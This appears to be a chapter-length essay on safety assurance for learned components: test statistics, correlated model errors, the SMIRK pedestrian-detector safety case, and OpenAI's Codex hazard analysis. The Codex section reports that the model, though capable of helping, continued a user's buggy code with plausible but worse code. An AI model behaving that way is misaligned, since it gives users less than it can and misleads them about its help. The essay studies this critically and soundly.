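They would also like several emergency guards, each suited to narrow conditions such as heavy traffic or a motorway, with a detector that selects the right one. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system is supposed to be safe its operational design domain. The National Academies point out that recognising the domain can depend on machine learning, for example when a car uses its cameras to check for fog, and so is subject to the same errors. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the domain may be simple enough to do reliably, but they offer only designs, and they end their paper by recommending that somebody build and evaluate a working car.

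### How much testing would be enough

If a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

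Aviation regulators require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing not be expected during the life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which implies a rate of no more than roughly one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a more lenient rule, under which n hours without failure give an even chance of another n hours without failure, and arrive at about 115,000 years.

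They describe levels of assurance by the failure rates that each can support. The rule of three gives the amount of testing that each would need:

| Level of assurance | Failure rate, per use or per hour | Failure-free uses or hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in a thousand | 3,000 |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

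Yet airliners are extremely safe. The National Academies put the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

Aircraft engineers can approve such systems because they know a lot about them before testing begins. If they have examined a design thoroughly enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them treat n failure-free hours as good grounds for expecting another 10n without failure. They don't need evidence for the aircraft's whole life at the start. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 flying hours, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing may be enough, and a first year without failures then supports more flying hours in the second.

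Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has criticised this step-by-step approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons to believe in the design. They agree with him that early users bear more risk, but argue that the risk is still acceptably low.

Developers don't have those prior reasons for a learned component. Nobody can inspect the weights and become 95% confident that they contain no faults. The National Academies expect faults, writing that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Without prior confidence, developers have to rely on testing alone, and the rule of three determines how much testing they need.

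### Road deaths and driverless miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

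Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. If nobody had died over those miles, the upper bound would be about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in 2016. Waymo's total has grown since then and may well have passed 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

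The human rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so it would be unfair to leave out that crash just because Waymo's car did nothing wrong.

The mileage is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are far more common. Waymo's own researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, though that is an inference from how crashes usually turn out. The record is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in heavy snow or unfamiliar cities, or of how safe another company's software would be.

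The public may also not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that the target might be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take about 30 billion miles without a death. But this target is based on a prediction about public opinion, and a regulator might reasonably disagree with the public. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so cars that were only twice as safe could save up to 20,000 lives a year if everyone used them.

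### Two detectors are not always better than one

If one detector is not reliable enough, an engineer might add a second. Suppose that each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one misses, perhaps because both struggle with dark clothing at night, both will miss 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, even though the correlation between their misses is only about 0.1.

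Testing can't easily rule out a correlation this small. By the rule of three, showing that the pair jointly misses no more than one pedestrian in a million takes 3 million cases without a joint miss, as many as a single detector would need to show the same miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to confirm independence to the standard that strong assurance needs, and no good reason to assume it. Some situations are hard for any detector. They mention a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise driverless taxi, and they doubt that any test set had included such an event.

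The best-known experiment on this question involved ordinary software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification for an imaginary missile-defence system. They ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. On two of the inputs, eight failed together. Several programmers had independently made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because of rounding.

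AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so someone who bought one to check the other might never have learned that it added almost nothing. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so better models will not necessarily be better checks on each other.

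An engineer needs to know both how often two models are wrong together and how often they then give the same answer, because models that agree whenever both are wrong might rarely be wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two. It takes the cases in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two models each get 10 questions wrong, with 5 questions in common, and give the same wrong answer on all 5, the score is 5 out of 15, or a third.

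Voting among several models can fail for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model scored 90.5%, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair, because someone choosing a model in advance may not know which is best, but a vote among 15 reasonably good models should have done much better if their errors had been independent.

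*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models in the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. The correlations also concern the size of forecasting errors rather than whether a detector misses someone, so they can't be used directly in the calculation for two detectors.

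All three sets of results come from language models answering questions. They make independence a poor assumption for learned detectors in cars, but they don't measure how strongly those detectors' errors are related. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that several different perception systems usually do better together than any one alone. A second detector is therefore probably worth having, but engineers can't multiply the two failure rates and put the result in a safety case. Detectors that use different kinds of sensor may share fewer errors, but engineers still have to measure how many they share.

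### Why test results expire

Reliability figures for mechanical parts often describe wear. Two brake pads from the same factory will wear out at different times. A neural network's weights don't wear out, and unless its designers add randomness, every copy always gives the same output for the same input. If the network mistakes a particular view of a cyclist for a shadow, it will do so whenever that view occurs, in every car that runs it. Any randomness in the failure rate comes from how often such views occur on the road.

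This is also true of faults in ordinary software, but faults can enter learned components in more ways. The National Academies list gaps in the training data, a tendency to sacrifice rare cases to do well on common ones, mistakes by the people who labelled the examples, and reliance on misleading clues, as when a system for telling bears from dogs learned to look for snow in the background.

A failure rate for a learned component therefore holds only for a particular mix of inputs. For example, a detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 1% of the test cases are at night, it will miss about 2 in 10,000 overall. If a taxi company then uses it for a service in which half the cases are at night, it will miss about 50 in 10,000, or 25 times as many. The detector is the same in both cases, and the test result was accurate for the mix of day and night cases in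 the test.

Real examples are common in medicine. The National Academies report that models trained on images from certain MRI scanners become less accurate on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on data from different hospitals. A learned controller for racing drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily after a small change to the track.

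Retraining creates a different problem, because it replaces the component that the engineers tested. When programmers change an aircraft's entertainment system, they can show that it is separate from the flight controls, so the old evidence about the controls still holds. Retraining a neural network may change any of its weights, and nobody can be sure that any part of its behaviour will stay the same. Even a model that is more accurate overall can get cases wrong that the old one got right. Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon studied these "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). If a car's new model fails to detect a child stepping out from behind a bus, and the old one would have succeeded, better accuracy elsewhere does little to make up for it.

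Under a strict reading of the rule of three, retraining resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. That is too pessimistic in practice, because developers can rerun old tests, replay recorded journeys and compare the two models' answers, which gives some reason to think the new model is at least as safe as the old one. But counting all the old mileage towards the new model requires an argument that retraining did no harm, and that argument is again hard to make for a learned component, because people don't understand well enough how it works.

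Developers can't avoid this by choosing not to retrain the model. The National Academies argue that a system working in the open world will keep encountering new things, such as unfamiliar kinds of vehicle, and needs regular retraining to handle them. Without retraining, the test data will gradually stop matching real conditions. But a developer who retrains often may never collect enough miles on a single version. Waymo's mileage, for instance, combines miles from many software releases.

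### When statistics may be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing could provide enough assurance for some applications that pose no immediate threat to life or critical assets. Showing a failure rate of 1 in a thousand takes only 3,000 trials without a failure. Even showing a rate of 1 in a million takes about five weeks if each trial lasts a second.

Bloomfield and Rushby set conditions for inferring reliability from test results, and most tests of AI do not meet them. The trials must be a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Somebody must be able to tell reliably which outputs are wrong, and there must be good reason to think that future use will resemble past use. Typical benchmarks do not meet the first condition, because researchers choose the questions for their difficulty or convenience. Correct answers to 3,000 benchmark questions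 therefore do not show that a model will fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its users.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a single failure makes the number of tests needed "astronomical", but a basic calculation gives a much smaller increase. One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wants the same bound needs a little under 60% more trials. Developers need to do more additional testing if they respond to the failure by retraining the model, because they then have a new component to test.

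Developers can supplement testing with checks designed for a particular hazard. For a system that decides on loans, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running each application several times with a different race or gender entered and comparing the decisions. They admit that this gives only weak grounds for believing the system is unbiased, since it may infer race from other data, such as a postcode. But it might support modest confidence when combined with valid statistical testing.

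The confidence a system needs depends on how widely it is used as well as on how bad each failure is. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations would meet Bloomfield and Rushby's description of modest assurance. At a billion conversations a day, it would give such advice 1,000 times daily.

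## A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Bloomfield and Rushby doubted that engineers could fully assure a learned component in most current uses, but a Swedish team has published a complete attempt. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. The team released the software, the argument and 185 gigabytes of images so that anyone could check their work. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

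SMIRK assists a human driver, who does all the steering and ordinary braking. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates how soon the car would hit each one. If that time is less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few hand-written rules exclude implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

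### Six stages

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work on a learned component into six stages. At each stage, engineers record their claims, evidence and assumptions. The full process involves 34 documents, data sets and other items.

| Stage | What engineers must show | What the SMIRK team produced |
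|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the vehicle needs from the learned component | A hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its roads, and a safety requirement for the vehicle |
| 2. Safety requirements | What the component must do, in measurable terms | Two safety requirements, six performance targets, four robustness requirements and a formal inspection of them |
| 3. Data | That the data suit those requirements | Twenty data requirements, three separate sets of images and automated tests of their contents |
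| 4. Training | That the developers made sound choices and the model works on their own test data | The trained model, a log of design choices and results on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | That the model works on data its developers have not used | Results from independent testers on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | That the component works inside the whole system | 76 simulated driving tests and a log of known errors |

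AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly the kind that developers train on labelled examples before use. It assumes that someone has already worked out the right safety requirements for the vehicle. The SMIRK team did this using ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise when a system works as intended but its design is not good enough for the situation. The standard is meant for accidents like the Williston crash, in which Tesla's Autopilot worked as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions.

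### From a hazard to a percentage

Engineers from the partner organisations identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for no good reason, which they called ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake. The driver can do nothing about ghost braking, which can also kill. The vehicle requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

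For missed pedestrians, the team turned this into a requirement that the learned component identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away. A car at 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, covers about 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the numerical targets. The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and must miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must also miss a pedestrian no more than once. The camera supplies ten images a second, so one miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, but a run of misses could leave too little time to brake.

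Each step follows from the one before until the 93% figure. Borg and colleagues took it from Hawkins and colleagues, who had used 0.93 as an example of how to write a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues' tests confirmed that SMIRK could meet this target, but not that the target is strict enough.

The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level of risk society accepts in a given context, and say that engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to discuss where it lies. To derive a detection rate from a tolerable number of deaths, the SMIRK team would have needed to know how often people step in front of cars on such roads, how often drivers fail to brake for them, and how many misses in a row make braking too late. They could have used a simulator to find only the last of these.

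The team's confidence in the driver also needs support. Uber relied on its operator in Tempe in much the same way. SMIRK's driver has more to do than Uber's operator had, and so is more likely to be watching the road. But Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to consider people's tendency to over-rely on automation when setting requirements, and SMIRK's published hazard ratings don't explicitly account for it.

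### Eight pedestrians

The team used eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in casual or office clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances from the car. Other scripts moved spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders across the road in 100 scenarios, as examples of objects for which SMIRK should not brake.

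The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must include pedestrians crossing at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box that marks a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team judged balance against Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed in Sweden and 50% of those in SMIRK's data. The share is lower in the data because the team added more women to reduce possible gender bias. It could not include girls or female construction workers, because the catalogue had none.

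The developers trained the detector on only three of the figures, all adults in casual or office clothes, along with some images of cylinders and empty roads. They used two more adults for their own tests. The final test used the remaining woman, the boy and the construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training or in the developers' tests. This made it harder than a test with new images of the same people. Still, the 208,884 images are weaker evidence than one might expect from so many, because they show three people and two shapes, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are often nearly identical.

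The developers used an existing network design, YOLOv5, for the detector without changing it. They set SMIRK to count an object as a pedestrian only when the network's confidence was at least 0.448, which kept false detections to 0.1% of images in their validation data. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had no part in building the model, then ran the final test.

### The results

| Target | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network's check |
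|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including those with no pedestrian. In images that contained a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time on its own and 98.0% with the check. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

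The detector alone failed the target for false detections, and SMIRK met it only with the check. Some of these false detections were of real people, because the testers counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the correct one by less than half. Braking for a child would still be right even if the box were badly drawn.

For the last row, the written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but the team judged the results against a limit of 3%. With the check on, SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed only under the looser limit. One of the limits may be a mistake, but the testers' conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement depends on which one is right.

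SMIRK also did worse than its averages when a pedestrian was at the edge of the picture, entering or leaving the camera's view. With its check, it missed the pedestrian in 226 of 1,031 such images, or 22%. Borg and colleagues record this in the log of known errors and say they expected it, because partly hidden people are a familiar problem for object detectors. But on a real road, someone who steps out close to the car may well first appear at the edge of the picture.

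### The edge of the domain

SMIRK's operational design domain is very small. The road is single-lane rural asphalt with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and green fields around it. The day is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would fall outside this domain because it happened at night and she was pushing a bicycle.

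The safety case applies only inside the domain, so SMIRK uses its second network, an autoencoder, to detect when it has left the domain. The autoencoder compresses a picture into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. It was trained on SMIRK's training images, so it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds 0.004, SMIRK classifies the object as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and does not brake for it.

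The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the autoencoder could not distinguish shapes from people because the background made up most of the picture. The team then gave it only the contents of the detector's box. The check therefore guards against unfamiliar objects but probably does much less about unsuitable weather or light. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to keep monitoring assumptions about such conditions while a system is in use. Their example is a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Borg and colleagues describe no such monitor for SMIRK, which would need one on a real road.

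The check also runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it. Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby's drone, SMIRK has no safe action to fall back on, because both braking and not braking can kill someone.

In the final test, the check removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, all less than 50 metres from the car. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of those misses, or 92%. Borg and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from their results for male pedestrians, since he was the only man in the final test. The autoencoder had been trained on three people in casual or office clothes, and he probably looked different enough that it reconstructed him poorly.

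He still appeared correctly in about 96% of his images. But once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images. If SMIRK had not already started braking, one bad image could prevent it from braking for him at all. This rule makes sense for a cone but is dangerous for a man who works on roads. The team adopted it because its domain never contains more than one object.

The National Academies also warn about the opposite error. A neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may treat a new object as familiar if the object differs only in other features. SMIRK rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the final test, but these look much less like people than a scarecrow does. The National Academies also recommend that systems respond cautiously to uncertainty. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow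 down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. But SMIRK can only brake fully or leave everything to the driver.

### The driving tests

In the last stage, the team tested the whole system in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team chose 25 that together covered every pairing of values, and added 13 scenarios with shapes. It then repeated all 38 scenarios, randomly changing the numbers by up to 10%.

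SMIRK braked in all 25 of the original pedestrian scenarios, each time at the first image after the radar's warning, and it never braked for a shape. It processed each image in at most 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 tests. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and SMIRK cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 metres per second to 15.99. Such a small drop is odd, since even one second of hard braking should have made a large difference, and Borg and colleagues do not explain it. Both tests counted as passes because SMIRK met the requirement to brake, although in Leveson's terms it was reliable but not safe in these tests.

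Counting repeats, 50 scenarios included pedestrians. Even if these had been a random sample of real emergencies, the rule of three would only support the claim that SMIRK fails to brake less than about 6% of the time.

### What the simulator leaves out

The team could complete this case because SMIRK has one task and makes two kinds of error, both of which engineers can count. The domain is small enough to list everyone who might appear in it. The model does not change after training, so the test results still apply to it. The simulator records exactly where each pedestrian is, so nobody has to label images by hand, and the team can simulate a child crossing in front of a car thousands of times without risk.

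The simulator also removes much of what makes roads difficult. Borg and colleagues say that nothing appears in their scenes unless they put it there, and that the scenery hardly varies apart from the clouds. The detector has therefore had very little practice at ignoring things that are not people, while a real country road has dogs, signposts, bins and shadows. Without the cylinders in its training data, it could not even tell pedestrians from simple shapes. In the simulated radar, all pedestrians share one signature and all shapes share another, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.

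Hawkins and colleagues require engineers who test in a simulator to show that it represents the real operating environment well enough. SMIRK doesn't need this evidence because the simulator is its operating environment. Anyone who wanted to put SMIRK in a car would need it, and it might be hard to find. In an earlier study, Borg and other researchers ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results. The National Academies list the move from simulated to real data as one of the standard reasons learned components perform worse in use than in testing. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but think the work on data and deployment would change the most.

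It is also unclear who vouches for the argument. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To go ahead, the project removed most of the record of which partner had done what and added disclaimers that make users responsible for all risks. This is understandable for a research project, but a safety case normally supports somebody's decision to put a system into use, and here nobody had to make that decision.

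### Where engineers see the gaps

SMIRK is the kind of system the National Academies had in mind in their 2025 review, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. They limit "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment, and distinguish their subject from "AI safety", which they call broader and less well defined. They associate AI safety with concerns such as privacy, security, fairness and economic inequality, the first three of which Amodei and colleagues had set apart from accidents in 2016. They do not list loss of control over advanced systems. They say the broader concerns may well deserve urgent attention, but leave them out of the review, along with purely digital systems such as chatbots.

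Even within these limits, the review finds that machine learning falls far short of what safety engineers need. The best vision algorithm it cites classifies 97.0% of images correctly on a standard benchmark, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The first figure describes a component tested on a set of pictures and the second a whole system in use, so they don't measure quite the same thing. But the National Academies conclude that better machine learning alone cannot close a gap this large. Engineers will have to add other sensors and safeguards, or components that reliably report their uncertainty about each input.

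The review partly blames how the two fields work. Machine learning researchers have mostly tried to improve the scores of single components, and seldom write formal specifications or analyse how a system might fail. Safety standards call for components that people can interpret and trace, but learned components mostly don't meet that requirement. The National Academies want a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. It would need, among other things, better tools for specifying training data, ways to detect when a model relies on misleading clues, and methods for tracing an error to its cause.

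Engineers can already record much of this in AMLAS, but it doesn't include the missing techniques. The SMIRK team could require its images to include every type of pedestrian in the domain, and could check that they did, because there were only eight types. The developers of a general-purpose model have no such list of what users will ask it to do. The National Academies think these models' broad knowledge could make them useful in safety-critical systems, but judge that their performance still falls short of safety standards. The models and their training data are so large that tracing an error to its source has so far been "virtually impossible".

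## OpenAI's hazard analysis of its Codex model

Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes code, had a far wider range of uses than SMIRK. People might ask it for anything from a video game to software for screening job applicants. OpenAI made Codex by further training one of its GPT models on public code from GitHub. From 2021, programmers could use it through Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, and other companies could build it into their products.

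Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, led the safety evaluation of Codex. She had earlier worked at Adelard, the British consultancy that Robin Bloomfield helped to found. USENIX, a computing association, says she verified safety-critical systems there. The AI Now Institute, the research organisation where she now works, says she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear plants. OpenAI summarised the results of the Codex evaluation in its main paper on the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then set out the method in full.

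OpenAI was preparing to give outsiders a model that wrote code better than any before it, and nobody knew much about how it would fail or what harm it might do. Khlaaf and her colleagues also wanted other developers to use the method, and in 2021 they called the analysis one milestone in what they hoped would be a much larger effort across companies and sectors.

### Testing before analysis

Safety engineers normally know roughly what a machine can do before they analyse its hazards. Khlaaf and colleagues did not know this about Codex, so they tested its abilities first.

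Existing measures mostly examined the code a program produced, for example by counting the possible paths through it. The OpenAI team graded the difficulty of the prompt instead. A prompt is harder if it is more abstract, because the model has to work out the program's structure itself. The requirements for an aircraft, for example, leave far more to decide than "Write a function that sorts this list". A prompt is also harder if it requires more complicated reasoning about what the program will do as it runs. The team took these criteria from the study of formal specifications, the precise logical descriptions that engineers write for critical software.

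| What the prompt required | How Codex did |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of related variables | Encouraging with two or three, poor with four or more |
| Reasoning about earlier and later states, such as never dividing by zero | Fairly good on short, narrow prompts; failed on complex and unusual ones |
| Coordinating processes that run at the same time | No correct solutions |
| Randomness | Good at generating random numbers; produced useful standard code for machine learning |
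| Designing a program with several modules | Struggled; did best within one function or module |
| Preventing secret information from leaking | Too far beyond its abilities for the team to devise a good prompt |

Codex often solved a common exercise but failed an unusual one of similar difficulty, and changing a single word could turn a right answer into a wrong one. An expert had to interpret the outputs, and the team published descriptions rather than scores. The results show roughly where Codex began to fail, but another engineer would find them hard to reproduce.

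### The ratings

The team looked for hazards from six sources: applications of the model, its alignment with what users intend, the design of the system around it, law and regulation, defence and security, and effects on the economy and the environment. They also defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, which ranges from injury to the erosion of democratic institutions; incitement or manipulation; discrimination; and errors of judgement that damage people's lives. The last kind excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

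They then rated each hazard for severity and likelihood, adapting the scales of MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard for system safety. A catastrophic hazard may kill someone or destroy a system. A critical one may put several people in hospital or cause a serious error affecting many. A major one injures a few people or causes them a serious error, and a minor one does no long-term harm. The two ratings together determine what managers must do:

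| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
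| E Improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" leaves senior managers to accept or reject the risk.

### Following one hazard

When a programmer using Copilot has a small mistake in her code, Codex may continue with code that looks good but contains further mistakes, even when it could have written something better. This is because it learned to produce code that resembled its training examples, not to help the user. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* calls this misalignment rather than incompetence because the model can do what the user wants but doesn't. Tests on models of different sizes suggested that the problem would persist and might get worse as models grew.

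Khlaaf and colleagues listed this hazard under alignment. The trigger is a prompt that contains a bug, and the possible effect is an insecure program that exposes the data of everyone who uses it. They rated the hazard 2B (critical and probable), which is unacceptable. They proposed three controls: tools that scan code for faults, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, they rated it 2C, which managers could accept. They would check the controls by having people attack the model and judge its answers.

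The step from B to C is hard to justify. On the military standard's example scale, it means making the event about ten times less likely, and the team had no measurements to show such an improvement. They acknowledged that how far each control lowers a rating was "still an open question". Training against malicious code may also do little to prevent accidental errors, and formal verification was not practical for Python, JavaScript and the other languages Codex mainly wrote in.

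It is also unclear what the likelihood refers to. An aircraft engineer can ask how often something will happen in the life of one plane, but the likelihood for Codex could be per suggestion, per programmer or across all programmers, and these figures would be very different. The 2021 paper, whose authors included all five who wrote the later one, said that misaligned behaviour of this kind was unlikely to cause significant harm in the models of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a rating that would require the company to stop operations.

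The capability tests mattered more for another hazard, in which a malicious group uses Codex to help build a weapon or an aerospace system. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. They suggested limiting how much code a user could request, and re-rated the hazard 3E. This is odd, because the new rating lowers the hazard's severity, whereas limits on use should lower the chance that such a weapon gets built. Both ratings are acceptable with review, so the change did not affect the decision. The original rating depended entirely on what Codex could do at the time, so the team called for continuous evaluation.

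The team worried about programmers "falling asleep at the wheel" and accepting bad suggestions, much as Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. They proposed highlighting the generated code and adding short delays to encourage people to read it. To choose among controls, they recommended a British legal principle that a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, weighing each measure's benefit against its cost.

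### Khlaaf's second thoughts

A year later Khlaaf, by then at the security company Trail of Bits, criticised the framework herself. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she wrote that the earlier work did not explain how to carry out such an assessment across many applications. Its six sources of hazard were too general to guide a systematic search.

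Khlaaf's main argument is that engineers can assess risk only for a stated use. Risk combines a hazard's severity and probability, which both depend on who uses the system, where and for what. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and has no procedure for approving vehicles in general. AI companies offer general-purpose models for almost any use, which creates too many possible harms for an overall assessment to be manageable. She recommends defining an operational design domain for each application, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assessing each one's risk separately.

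Her template therefore starts with one of 17 areas of use, such as law or human health. Assessors then consider the people involved, the part of the system where harm might begin, the groups that might suffer most and the assets at risk. One of her examples is a classifier that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If the training data contain too few people with dark skin, it may miss their cancers. She rates this hazard 2B. The same gap would matter much less in an app that sorts holiday pictures.

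Khlaaf also changed the severity scale. The 2022 scale rated discrimination as critical if it might put several people in hospital, which is a poor test for something like a biased hiring program. In 2023 any mental or physical harm was enough. She left estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper and called it an open problem, because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can define the probability better for a narrower use, but they still have to estimate it.

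### Alignment and safety

Khlaaf also argues that AI researchers have confused alignment with safety. In engineering, a requirement is a statement of what people want from a system. Alignment means that the system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value, so she classes it as a requirement. But a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm, as Leveson's reliable brakes did.

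Codex can do what a user wants and still cause harm. If a user asks for a program that guesses people's gender from their names and Codex writes a good one, the program may still misgender people. A version of Codex that followed every instruction would also help somebody build a surveillance tool. Khlaaf objected that treating alignment as safety let companies avoid looking for such harms.

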